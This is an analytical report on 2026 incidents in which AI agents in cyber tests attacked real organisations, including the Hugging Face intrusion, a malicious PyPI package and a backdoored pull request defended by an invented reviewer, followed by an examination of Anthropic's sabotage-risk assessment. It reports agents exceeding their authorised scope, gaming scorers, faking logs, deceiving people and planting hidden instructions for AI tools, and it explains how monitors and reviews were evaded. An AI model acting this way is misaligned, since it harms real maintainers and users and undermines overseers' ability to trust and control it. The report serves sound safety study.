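Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, and Wijk and colleagues could not find out why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day and announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, wrote to ask whether the attack had affected its data.

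On 19 July, OpenAI staff began shutting down the ExploitGym runs in response to an alert about agents attacking the company's own infrastructure. The next day they deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and found stolen Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after a break-in on its own systems. Through this exchange, the companies learned that they were investigating the same incident. On 25 July OpenAI ended all training and use of the research model.

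### New flaws and ordinary mistakes

The attack combined flaws that nobody had known about with mistakes that security teams have warned against for decades.

| Where | What let the agents through | New or ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Artifactory | Several flaws in the software | New |
| Artifactory | One login shared by many separate test runs | Ordinary |
| Hugging Face's dataset servers | Flaws in how they processed uploaded data | New |
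| Hugging Face user accounts | Logins that users had left in public | Ordinary |
| A customer's system at Modal, a cloud company | An entry point that asked for no login | Ordinary |
| OpenAI's servers, 19 July | A published Linux flaw, still open on that machine | Ordinary |

Willison (2026) counted eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI in the notes for the repaired version of Artifactory. A company could not have patched those beforehand, but the design was still at fault because it gave untrusted agents a shared service with a path to the internet. The Linux case is another example of the risk that published fixes create for unpatched machines. Agents found a public exploit and adapted it to a machine that lacked the update.

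### What the agents were after

OpenAI attributes the agents' behavior to reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well. It says the agents went to Hugging Face to find the solutions. Wijk and colleagues think most of them were instead trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

Within hours of the board's creation, agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, which gave them the answer to every task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained each flag. Most of what they did next, including the attack, was an attempt to get around that check. OpenAI hadn't implemented the check, so the agents could have submitted the flags on the first evening and received full marks.

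To test their interpretation, Wijk and colleagues took 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and had their reasoning classified by motive. Access to the scorer, or information about it, appeared as a motive in 97 cases, and solutions or other agents' records in 89. The scorer was the main motive for around 60 agents, and solutions or records for roughly 30. The two motives overlap, so the exact split is doubtful, but the split matters for prevention because keeping answer keys off the internet would not have deterred an agent that already had the answers.

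In their written reasoning, the agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One concluded, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Among the few that held back, one refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner from a hijacked system because it would be social engineering. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none did.

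Agents also tampered with the record of their own actions, mainly to deceive the scorer. About 7% of the transcripts contained at least one faked result. The faked results that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious attempts, but such tampering could mislead an investigator, who would normally start with the agent's log to find out why a model wrote a bad patch.

The claims about the agents' motives are less reliable than the counts of messages and agents. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis, including the classification of motives. Instances of the same model had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues caught the model making errors in its review and adopting the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and they cannot rule out that it misled them.

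### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that it checked 141,006 test runs and found six, or about one in 23,500, in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation. The rate at which models attack real systems would be much higher if it counted only the runs in which a model came across one.

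These models did not have to break out of the test environment, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied it, had left it connected to the internet. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. They were looking for a hidden flag on a fictional company's network, and their instructions set no limits on where to look.

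In the first incident, the fictional company shared its name with a real one. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It eventually recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In another incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application using well-known methods. It stopped on its own when it worked out that the target was real. Neither of the two victims Anthropic managed to contact had noticed anything.

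In the remaining incident, Claude Mythos 5 found setup instructions that told the fictional company's programmers to install a Python package that did not exist. It wrote a malicious package and published it under that name on PyPI, the real Python package registry, expecting the company's machines to install it. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour. In that time, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it.

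One of the 15 belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to scan them for malware. The hidden code sent the company's credentials to a collection point that Mythos had set up, and Mythos used them to get further into the company's systems. Mythos had no prior information about the company. This was a supply-chain attack because the code reached the company in a package from a registry it trusted.

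The incident was small, and the model avoided the hardest part of such an attack by using a new package, which had no existing users and no maintainer who had to accept the code. Anthropic mentions that automated scanners installed the package, so perhaps few of the 15 systems belonged to people who wanted it. The incident shows that a model can write a payload, distribute it through a public registry and use what it sends back, all without a person's help. It leaves open whether a model could get the same payload into an established library.

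Mythos nearly reached the right conclusion early in the run, when it reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet it was using was fake, partly because the date on the systems was 2026. It still believed this during a long search for a phone number, and then an email address, to register an account. Anthropic concedes that this search fell short of how it wants the model to behave.

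### Would it happen outside a test?

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack an outlier that came from impossible tasks, persistent models and the influence of other agents. After the incident it built a test of how readily models attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and surrounding software of its released products could reduce this tendency by a factor of more than 100. Anthropic likewise says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked its own incidents, which it considers closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values.

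That explanation is mostly persuasive for Anthropic's cases. The models were told to break into something and were mistaken about what was real, so their conduct lies somewhere between doing what a user asked and honest error. The explanation fits Opus 4.7 least well, since it carried on after recognising a real company. Anthropic notes that the newest of the three models behaved best, but that three incidents under different conditions are not a controlled comparison.

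OpenAI's case is harder to attribute to the test, because similar behavior had appeared in training on ordinary office work. On 8 May, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files it couldn't open, and it tried to break through Artifactory to get them. Another agent had to make a social media post show a particular time. The page had no setting for this, so the agent took full control of the machine and changed the time there, and it was rewarded for doing so. OpenAI later found in a review that such probing became more common as one of the training runs behind the research model progressed.

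A hundredfold reduction is also less reassuring if the starting rate is high. If one agent in ten attacked surrounding systems when stuck, safeguards that cut the rate a hundredfold would leave one in a thousand, and a million runs in which agents got stuck would still produce about a thousand attempts. Most likely, agents' tendency to cross boundaries when blocked does carry over to ordinary use, while an attack on this scale needed a shared channel, very large budgets and nobody watching.

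The law firm Lowenstein Sandler observed that the first two disclosures, made within nine days, did not establish an industry pattern. Test breaches at Meta and Google came later, so a quirk of one company's training is an unlikely explanation, but a list of incidents isn't enough to work out how often such breaches happen. Wijk and colleagues, citing a report from the UK's AI Security Institute, write that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards.

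### What the developers changed

OpenAI removed Artifactory from the test environment. It now requires risky agents to run inside virtual machines, which each imitate a separate computer, behind two independent network barriers. This is a better fix than the one in early July, which closed one route and lasted about a day.

OpenAI has also extended a system that reads models' reasoning and actions during training and tests and alerts staff to signs of trouble. It says the extended system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach. That is easier to claim in hindsight, and the system depends on models continuing to write down their intentions as openly as these did. An alert did reach people on 27 June, but they let the run continue. The more useful change is probably a new rule that staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert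 is false.

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it first saw signs of the problem, and promised closer monitoring and stricter checks on outside suppliers. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) records that Anthropic also temporarily halted AI training. Anthropic thinks its models would probably have stayed off the internet if the instructions had specified which systems were off limits. Clearer instructions are worth having, but hundreds of OpenAI's agents disregarded an instruction to use only one vulnerability.

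Both companies are also changing how they train their models, though the evidence is most limited here. METR wants investigations to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misconduct and whether the planned remedies address it. The Decoder reports that this could take weeks or months. The six days at OpenAI covered neither question.

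## The AI agent that tried to add malware to a real project

In late July 2026, an agent running Mythos 5 sent malicious code, disguised as a bug fix, to the maintainer of a real open-source project. The agent was taking a test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines what new models can do. Unlike the package that another Mythos 5 agent published on PyPI, this change needed the maintainer's approval. A student with no connection to the test spotted the malware, and the maintainer refused the change.

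### The test

According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks for an agent to break into. Seven models made 122 attempts, including 43 by Mythos 5 and 35 by GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI (2026) adds that the agents had to get through three connected environments to retrieve a flag. Their instructions listed the networks they were allowed to attack and several systems they were not.

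AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, as OpenAI had for ExploitGym. It had also given the agents open internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. The agents had no need to break out of their sandbox, and AISI found that none of them tried.

AISI had recent reasons to be wary of this set-up. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face two weeks earlier. AISI had also just reported that every model it tested tried to cheat in some of its cyber evaluations, meaning that it took an out-of-scope or forbidden action to reach the goal, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). AISI admits that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough.

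### A real fix with malware beside it

Gooding (2026) reports in *UK Cyber Test* that the most serious run lasted 34.5 hours. While looking for a way into the range, the Mythos 5 agent searched the public internet for words from the range's fictional setting.

Two coincidences then misled it, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). One of the words matched the name of a repository on GitHub, the site where many open-source projects keep their code. This led the agent to another developer, whose email domain also appeared in the agent's DNS cache, the list of internet names its machine had recently looked up. Neither developer had anything to do with AISI.

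The agent concluded from this that a computer inside the range would automatically install updates of the real project's software, and that it could take over that computer by getting malicious code into the next release. The inference was wrong, so the plan could not have worked. But if the maintainer had accepted the change, it would have infected the computers of people working on the code, and later those of anyone who downloaded the program's installer.

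Before submitting anything, the agent looked up the maintainers, checked that one email address was live, and used past activity to estimate when its target would be online. It then opened a pull request under a false identity. The pull request contained a working bug fix and a hidden dropper, a small program that downloads further malware. The agent had designed the dropper to stay inactive during the project's automated tests.

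Besides the pull request, the agent sent maintainers five file transfers under invented names, according to Gooding. Two contained malicious files, and three urged the maintainers to merge the code. The agent also posted a bug report with instructions for AI coding tools to download and run a script. The instructions were hidden from people reading the page but visible to the tools. Willison describes a diagram from AISI's technical report that also includes a forged bot message, saying to the next AI agent to read it that a pull request already had approval.

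SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) relays the account of Sinan Can Demir, the 24-year-old University of Texas at Dallas student who reported the malware and whom Reuters later interviewed. Demir wrote publicly that the pull request contained malware and that the maintainer should not merge it. The agent denied this and claimed that the suspicious code was accidentally left over from private testing. It also rewrote the history of its changes to remove the evidence, while adding a new version of the payload.

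The agent then commented from a second GitHub account, posing as a user of the software who had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. In its reasoning, it planned to post this comment a few minutes after its own rebuttal so that the two would look independent. It used the first account to thank the second for the "independent verification".

Demir did not know that he was arguing with an AI, and the replies from both accounts made him doubt his conclusion. He ran the code in a sandbox and used Claude to help evaluate it, which convinced him that he had been right. During the test, the agent was briefly able to run commands inside the sandbox, but it did not escape or obtain any credentials. The maintainer closed the pull request, citing the malware.

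### Why AISI called the margin narrow

AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says several attempts nearly succeeded. The attempts failed because people were vigilant, and AISI does not expect vigilance to reliably stop a more capable agent.

The project depended on somebody reading the change, because most of the other protections would not have helped. The automated tests would have passed, since the fix worked and the malware did nothing while they ran. GitHub's sign-up checks blocked some of the agent's attempts to register accounts, but it found a way around them. A signature on the finished release would only have confirmed that the release, including the malware, came from the project.

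AISI credits the maintainer with catching the code, while The Hacker News and SC Media give Demir more of the credit. The difference matters because a project can require maintainer review but can't rely on a suspicious outsider stepping in. The maintainer might have refused the change anyway, but nobody can tell from this case because the warning came first.

Demir was also careful to run the code in an isolated container. If he had run it directly on his own computer, the agent would have had a foothold there instead.

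The agent went through three versions of its payload, and The Hacker News reports that it replaced each one after people called it out. It is somewhat reassuring that neither the new code nor the invented reviewer got the change accepted once somebody was suspicious. But this defense depended on somebody becoming suspicious, which is less likely in a project whose maintainers already have more reports than they can read.

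Gooding worries that agents could repeat the same approach across many projects at once. If 95% of projects caught a pull request like this one, an agent that tried 200 projects would still get malware into about ten. One catch is very weak evidence of the real percentage.

AISI's own discovery of the attack also involved some luck. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring flagged traffic from an agent that had got around GitHub's restrictions by using Tor, a network that disguises where a connection comes from. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* points out that this looked odd because the agents already had legitimate internet access. AISI's staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. But the unsanctioned activity had started on 25 July, and an agent that used only its ordinary connection would not have set off the alert. AISI had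 no system for monitoring the agents' actions as they happened.

### Seventeen actions against two

AISI reviewed all 122 runs (212,840 messages) and listed 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took 2. An "action" is not a consistent unit, so these counts don't show that Mythos is eight or nine times as dangerous.

Most of the 17 came from the agent behind the pull request. An agent can add three entries to the list while carrying out one plan, by submitting malware, inventing a reviewer to praise it and emailing the maintainer. A single entry can also cover several activities. One of Sol's two actions, as OpenAI describes it, could reasonably be counted as four, because Sol reused another agent's GitHub token (a kind of password), tried to recover an account, worked around request limits and registered with several outside services.

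Counting runs is fairer than counting actions. AISI says both of Sol's actions came from a single run, so the other nine runs were Mythos 5's.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an out-of-scope action | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| The five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The gap is still large, but these percentages aren't reliable rates either. The Hacker News notes that AISI does not present the split as a comparison or establish in its report that the models worked under matching conditions. The tests used two ranges of different difficulty, and some runs had faulty instructions. The five other models also averaged only about nine runs each. A model that went out of scope in one run out of ten would have nearly a 40% chance of staying in scope in all nine.

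The runs also influenced one another. One Mythos 5 agent left a GitHub token in a public place, and agents in other runs found it and took over the account. They used a shared repository as a message board, much as OpenAI's agents had used Artifactory. The token Sol reused came from another company's agent, so one of Sol's two actions might not have happened if Sol had been the only model in the test. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) describes the token as a deliberate leak for other agents to find, whereas Gooding says the agent put it there because its payload needed it. If Gooding is right, the cooperation began more or less by accident, although the agents later left one another written instructions.

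AISI's earlier figures on cheating are closer to real rates because they give a share of test runs. Sol did worse, trying to cheat in 12.6% of runs compared with 7.8% for Mythos Preview. AISI used a broader definition of cheating in those tests and an older Mythos model, so the results do not contradict the July count, but they are a good reason not to rank the companies by it.

Some of the less publicised actions did affect systems outside AISI. The agent that exposed the token also put malicious Python files into repositories that GitHub's Dependabot service was processing. Dependabot automatically checks which outside packages a project uses. The agent's code ran in at least 53 of Dependabot's containers, although AISI found no sign that it escaped from them. As with the draft pull request at Hugging Face, an automated system ran the code without human approval.

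Sol also exposed a server containing attack code to the public internet in an attempt to get a machine in the range to contact it. The attack failed, and OpenAI says there is no evidence that any real system contacted the server. iTnews reports that four Mythos 5 runs exposed attack tools in a similar way.

### Causes

Nobody had asked the agent to deceive anyone. AISI believes it resorted to deception because it was trying to complete a hard task and kept looking for other methods after the obvious ones had failed.

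AISI had made the task harder by mistakenly giving agents on the more difficult range the instructions for the easier one, SC Media reports. In the two most serious Mythos 5 runs, those instructions prohibited attacks on the machine that the agents were meant to attack first, so an agent that followed them had no legitimate way to begin. This resembles the impossible tasks in ExploitGym, and AISI thinks there is good reason to believe that nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules. AISI adds that this explains only part of what happened, because some agents behaved the same way even when they had all the instructions they needed.

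The instructions also didn't specify what the agents could use the internet for or forbid them from deceiving people. AISI says it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training, which is supposed to make them act as people intend, needed such instructions.

Willison finds the incident "entirely unsurprising", given that AISI had removed the classifiers and put no limits on network access. He is right that the agent needed a connection to reach the maintainer, but that does not explain why it used the connection to invent a reviewer. Later experiments suggest that most models in its position would have acted differently.

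*Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports on these experiments, which Anthropic published on 23 October. Anthropic restarted the task many times from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of these replays, while three other models did so in 0 to 13%. The task, the faulty instructions and the history were presumably the same for all four, so the difference must come largely from the models.

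Anthropic got the 83% figure by replaying a run known to have led to an attack, so it is not the chance that Mythos 5 attacks someone when it gets a hard task. In July, 34 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs involved no out-of-scope action. The comparison with other models may also be a little unfair, because they had to continue from notes and plans Mythos had written. They might follow such plans less readily than their own, or go along with an attack they would never have thought of.

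### Did the agent know that the people were real?

The agent chose its target by mistake. If it also believed the maintainer was a character in the exercise, much of what it did would look like honest error, although the malware would still have infected real people's computers.

In August, AISI called the evidence mixed. At one point the agent wrote, "It seems more likely that we're actually in 2026 and GitHub is genuinely real." Mythos 5 had drawn the opposite conclusion in the test behind the PyPI incident, where it took the date 2026 as a sign that the internet was fake. Yet according to iTnews, the agent appears to have decided that the developers were part of the scenario. The two beliefs are compatible, since a tester could set up accounts on the real GitHub for an agent to find.

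AISI's October results are more damaging. AISI repeatedly told Mythos 5 that the targets were real people with no connection to the test. When asked whether going ahead would cause harm, the model often acknowledged the risk and went ahead anyway. Anthropic had found something similar in September. It edited the transcript of the PyPI incident to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, and Mythos 5 still took offensive actions.

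So even if the agent was mistaken in July, correcting it probably would not have reliably stopped it, which makes it hard to attribute the incident to confusion alone. Kumari reports AISI's interpretation that Mythos 5 often treated real targets as simulated in its reasoning to justify what it was doing. Another possibility is that a model that has seen many artificial exercises learns to disbelieve anyone who says a target is real. The two explanations call for different remedies, and the model's written reasoning may not be accurate enough to show which is right.

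However, Risky Bulletin says that AISI's technical report records the model sometimes holding back from more extensive hacking, so it did not treat everything on the internet as an acceptable target.

AISI ran the original test and Anthropic made the model, so neither is a neutral judge of what went wrong. In August, AISI said it intended to have METR conduct an independent review and that the two organisations were still working out its scope. AISI is also checking its older tests for similar behaviour that nobody noticed at the time, and had scanned about 40,000 transcripts by August.

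### GPT-6 Astra in a simulated attack

Outside testers have since seen similar behavior from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in tests that put no real maintainers at risk. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra targeted simulated maintainers and created fake identities.

A model from a different company could therefore behave in much the same way, which makes it less likely that the July incident came only from a peculiarity of Mythos 5. According to Kumari, AISI drew a similar conclusion in October because other models had also carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulated tests.

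OpenAI's own results suggest the opposite. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of whether models go beyond their authorised target when a task is hard or impossible. It says that, without the safeguards used in its products, Sol did this in 48% of cases and Astra in 0%. Socket, which sells protection against supply-chain attacks, complains that the launch announcement gave these figures but left out the independent findings, which appear only in the longer system card.

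Both sets of results could be correct. OpenAI's test grew out of one incident, and Astra may have learned to avoid that kind of misconduct without becoming more careful in general. A model that never oversteps in one test but attacks maintainers in another behaves very differently depending on the situation, so the 0% is much less reassuring.

Clearer instructions would probably help, but they do not remove the problem. Futurum's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra sometimes, though not usually, overstepped a task's limits even when AISI spelled them out, and that its actions included simulated supply-chain attacks. This makes it less likely that AISI could have prevented the July incident just by adding a sentence about GitHub.

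The simulation may overstate how often such attacks would succeed, since a simulated maintainer might be easier to fool than a real one. Astra might also have guessed that the people were simulated, in which case some of its attacks are weak evidence of what it would do to real people. The results also don't measure how likely Astra is to hide malware in a patch when a programmer asks it to fix a bug.

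## Anthropic's assessment of whether its models would sabotage code

Anthropic has tried to estimate how likely its own models are to sabotage the work people give them, for instance by hiding backdoors in code. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) made the first such estimate in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for a requirement that the company's safety policy might later impose. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from "very low" to "low" because of what models had recently done in cybersecurity tests.

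The most detailed public version of the reasoning is Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), released with Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April.

### The question Anthropic asked

Anthropic considers a model that writes much of a powerful organisation's critical code and uses this access to tamper with the organisation's systems in a way that makes a later disaster more likely. The assessment excludes honest mistakes and deliberate misuse by people, but includes harmful side effects, such as a model opening a security hole just to finish its task.

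Code backdoors are one of six routes to harm that Anthropic examined. In this scenario, Mythos Preview would plant vulnerabilities in Anthropic's systems that people are unlikely to notice but that later AI models could easily find. Any large body of code already has accidental vulnerabilities, so a planted one would add much danger only if it were considerably more useful to those later models. Anthropic thinks planting one that useful would take careful strategy, many attempts, or both.

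The assessment hardly covers customers. Anthropic excluded risks from external use because it had not released the model generally, although the Project Glasswing partners were getting access. Its earlier assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 was broader. METR's (2026) review of that assessment lists eight routes to harm, including sabotage at other AI developers and in major governments, but none covers an ordinary company or volunteer project that accepts a bad patch.

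Anthropic's threshold for harm is also high. Malware in a few hundred small projects would be terrible for their users, but it might not contribute to the kind of catastrophe whose risk Anthropic is rating. A maintainer could therefore have good reason to worry even if the risk is "very low" in Anthropic's sense.

### Aims, consistency and detection

Anthropic argues that Mythos Preview probably has no aims that would lead it to try to plant a backdoor. It also argues that if the model did have such aims, it would struggle to pursue them secretly over many separate tasks, and somebody would probably notice.

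Anthropic looked for training tasks that might reward a model for gaining power and found none that worried it. Its tests and its employees' everyday use of the model showed no sign of a consistent hidden goal, but the model did tend to ignore instructions when a technical obstacle got in the way. In fewer than two responses in a million, it was also dishonest about ignoring them or made this harder to notice. All the severe cases came from earlier versions of the model.

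Anthropic concluded that if Mythos Preview ever put a vulnerability into code, it would most likely do so to get past an obstacle. Anthropic had no evidence that the model would hide the vulnerability from reviewers. In a less reassuring test, an outside partner gave an early version of the model some AI research in which small acts of sabotage had already begun. That version was more than twice as likely as Opus 4.6 to continue the sabotage.

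Anthropic distinguishes coherent misalignment, in which a model has the same bad aim in most of its work, from misbehavior that occurs only in particular situations. Coherent misalignment is more dangerous because many small acts can add up and the model is more likely to use its best opportunities. It is also easier to find because the model has to hide its aim almost everywhere.

Mythos Preview was not good at keeping secrets. In a test called SHADE-Arena, a model must complete a hidden task alongside its official one without being noticed. Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time when it reasoned at length, while earlier models almost never did. In another test, Anthropic gave models a password and told them never to reveal it, and none of its recent models could reliably protect it through a long conversation.

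A model with something to hide might fail such tests on purpose. Anthropic thinks this unlikely, partly because the SHADE-Arena scores rose plausibly from one model to the next, but it was surprised that the older Opus 4.6 protected its password better. In a separate test, Mythos Preview had several suspiciously good answers and submitted a worse one to look less suspicious. A technical error also let the scoring system see the model's written reasoning in about 8% of its trial-and-error training episodes. Anthropic doesn't know whether this taught the model to leave things out of its reasoning.

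The case for detection relies on human code review, automated monitoring and ordinary security measures. These don't have to catch every backdoor, because finding one would start a search for others. If reviewers had a 10% chance of spotting each backdoor, a model that planted 20 would get them all through about 12% of the time, but a model that planted one would succeed 90% of the time.

Anthropic rates three protections against backdoors as "moderate": the model's likely lack of bad aims, Anthropic's monitoring, and its other security measures. It doesn't give a probability for any of them. If each failed independently one time in ten, all three would fail together one time in a thousand. But they aren't fully independent, because the evidence about the model's aims and the confidence in monitoring both depend on the model being bad at keeping secrets. If the model is better at this than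 the tests suggest, both are weaker.

### One attempt or several

Anthropic also argues that a model that attempted sabotage at all would probably do so more than once, which would give people more chances to notice. Suppose a model has *n* good opportunities and acts on each with probability *p*, independently of the others. If it wanted to act exactly once, its best choice would be *p* = 1/*n*. Its chance of acting exactly once would then be

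(1 − 1/*n*)^(*n* − 1),

which falls towards 37% as *n* grows. The remaining 63% is the chance that it never acts or acts at least twice. (Anthropic's footnote gives the formula for the 37% as if it were for the 63%, but the percentages are right.)

The 63% chance of at least one sabotage attempt is a weaker result than it looks, because it leaves a 37% chance that the model never acts. The chance of two or more attempts is only 26%, so about 58% of the cases with any sabotage involve exactly one attempt.

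The likelihood of repeated attempts depends on how often the model is inclined to act. If it would make five attempts on average, 97% of the cases with any sabotage would involve more than one attempt. If it would make 0.1 on average, about 95% would involve only one. The argument therefore works well against a determined saboteur but poorly against a model that plants a flaw only in rare circumstances. Anthropic responds that those circumstances probably won't coincide with a chance to do serious damage. That's reasonable for its own systems, but less so for a model that writes patches for thousands of projects and has thousands of chances to do some damage.

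### What good conduct in tests can prove

Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that in about 29% of the transcripts from its behavioural testing, Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested but didn't write this down. Researchers could detect the suspicion only by examining the model's internal activity. Good behaviour in those transcripts is weak evidence of how the model would behave when it thought nobody was checking.

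Anthropic tried suppressing the internal activity associated with a model suspecting that it is being tested. The model then became somewhat more willing to follow harmful instructions, but its tendency to deceive or seek power changed little. This is moderately reassuring, but Anthropic did not use the technique in its most realistic tests and cannot show that the technique would reliably expose a model that behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested.

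Anthropic relies more on records of its employees' real work than on tests, which a model might recognise. These records are much better evidence of everyday conduct, but they can't rule out rare sabotage. If a model sabotaged one task in a million, there would be about a 90% chance that a hundred thousand tasks contained no sabotage.

In an exercise at Anthropic, researchers trained a model to introduce bugs into code only after it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file. Auditors using the methods that Anthropic applies to its real models did not detect this behaviour, although they had succeeded in the three earlier exercises. Anthropic's monitoring did catch the model when it planted the bugs, and the company points out that its employees weren't using models in the way that triggered the behaviour. Customers presumably use models in many ways that employees don't,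 and Anthropic may not be monitoring that use. Anthropic expects such narrow behaviour to be especially hard to find if an outsider put it there.

Redwood Research questioned whether the April assessment would have caught even a coherently misaligned model. But it thought models at Mythos Preview's level were unlikely to cause a catastrophe, so it did not conclude that the model was dangerous. If Redwood is right, the low rating rests more on general expectations about such models than on the tests.

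A model that suspects it is being tested may behave worse rather than better, as in the PyPI incident, which began with such a suspicion. Tests can therefore also make a model look more dangerous than it is, although Mythos 5 misbehaved even when Anthropic made the setting more clearly real.

There is also direct evidence that models can sabotage code. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) includes it among four kinds of misconduct by leading models working as agents. Such case studies can show what is possible, but not how often it happens in ordinary programming.

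### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's ratings changed little until August 2026.

| Date | What Anthropic assessed | Rating of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use that summer | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Very low |
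| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Very low, but higher than before Mythos Preview |
| August 2026 | Risk report on its models | Low |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Low |

In April, Anthropic called Mythos Preview both its best-aligned model and probably its riskiest. It compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* objects that people can avoid a mountain, but with AI they are more like passengers on a plane. The objection applies well to software, since most people who install an update have no say in whether a model wrote part of it.

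At least one of the later "very low" ratings relied on an earlier one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 compares the model with Fable 5, which the company had already rated "very low". Anthropic wrote that Opus 5 was no more capable overall and had no new worrying tendencies. But Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two configurations of the same model, and Mythos 5 published the PyPI package and later tried to get malware past a maintainer. Evidence of bad behavior by Mythos 5 therefore also weakens the case for Opus 5's rating.

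Anthropic published the Opus 5 system card on 24 July, the day after it first saw signs that its models had broken into real organisations and the day before the unsanctioned activity at AISI began.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised the rating in its August risk report because of recent cybersecurity incidents. In its system card of 1 September for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty about its earlier assessment, not to the discovery of a hidden aim. The higher rating was already in place when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 later that month.

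The July incidents count against some parts of Anthropic's argument more than others. They give little sign of an aim that persists across tasks, since the agents were trying to complete the tasks their testers had set. Anthropic had predicted this sort of misconduct in April, but it had not predicted secrecy like that of the Mythos 5 agent that hid malware beside a bug fix. After that incident, it is hard to expect a model that takes a forbidden shortcut to do so openly.

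The incidents are less informative about detection. The malware was clumsy enough for a student to spot, which fits Anthropic's view that its models aren't subtle. But Anthropic discovered its own breaches only when it searched old records. That failure doesn't prove that a backdoor in the company's own code would have gone unnoticed, because Anthropic had said in April that its main monitoring did not cover most tests. However, the monitoring was missing during some of the models' most dangerous work.

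More evidence has come out since August, most importantly AISI's October finding that telling Mythos 5 its targets were real often didn't stop it. If "low" was the right rating before that finding, it may now slightly understate the risk from Mythos 5, but nobody outside Anthropic can say by how much because the rating has no number attached.

Before the July incidents, the blogger thezvi argued in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the risk was rising because models' abilities were improving faster than their alignment. He regards the lack of a disaster so far as only modest evidence of safety. This argument applies especially to code sabotage, since a well-hidden backdoor would not appear in the record of incidents.

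Outsiders can check only part of Anthropic's reasoning, because the public version of the April assessment has passages removed. Anthropic promised to show the full text to some external reviewers. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains rules for choosing external reviewers of its risk reports and giving them access. A METR researcher spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring and found several new ones, though none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about.

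### OpenAI and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's closest equivalents are narrower. Its "Critical" cyber rating for GPT-6 Astra concerns how much harm the model's abilities could do, not how likely the model is to use them unasked. The test OpenAI built after the Hugging Face attack does measure conduct, and Astra never went beyond its authorised target there. But a model could stay within its target in a hacking exercise and still put a backdoor in a program it was writing for a customer.

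The next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse. According to a Reuters report of September 2026, "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports", the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, and OpenAI dropped its plan to release it to the public in October. Anthropic thinks this tendency, though different from planting backdoors, is the one most likely to lead to a backdoor. A model that ignores a limit to finish a hacking task might also weaken a security check to make its code run.

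The result also suggests that good conduct in one model doesn't guarantee it in the next. Anthropic had warned in April that alignment is very sensitive to the details of a model's final training and that its assessment would not automatically apply to later models. When a customer's coding agent switches to a new model, the old model's rating may be of little use.

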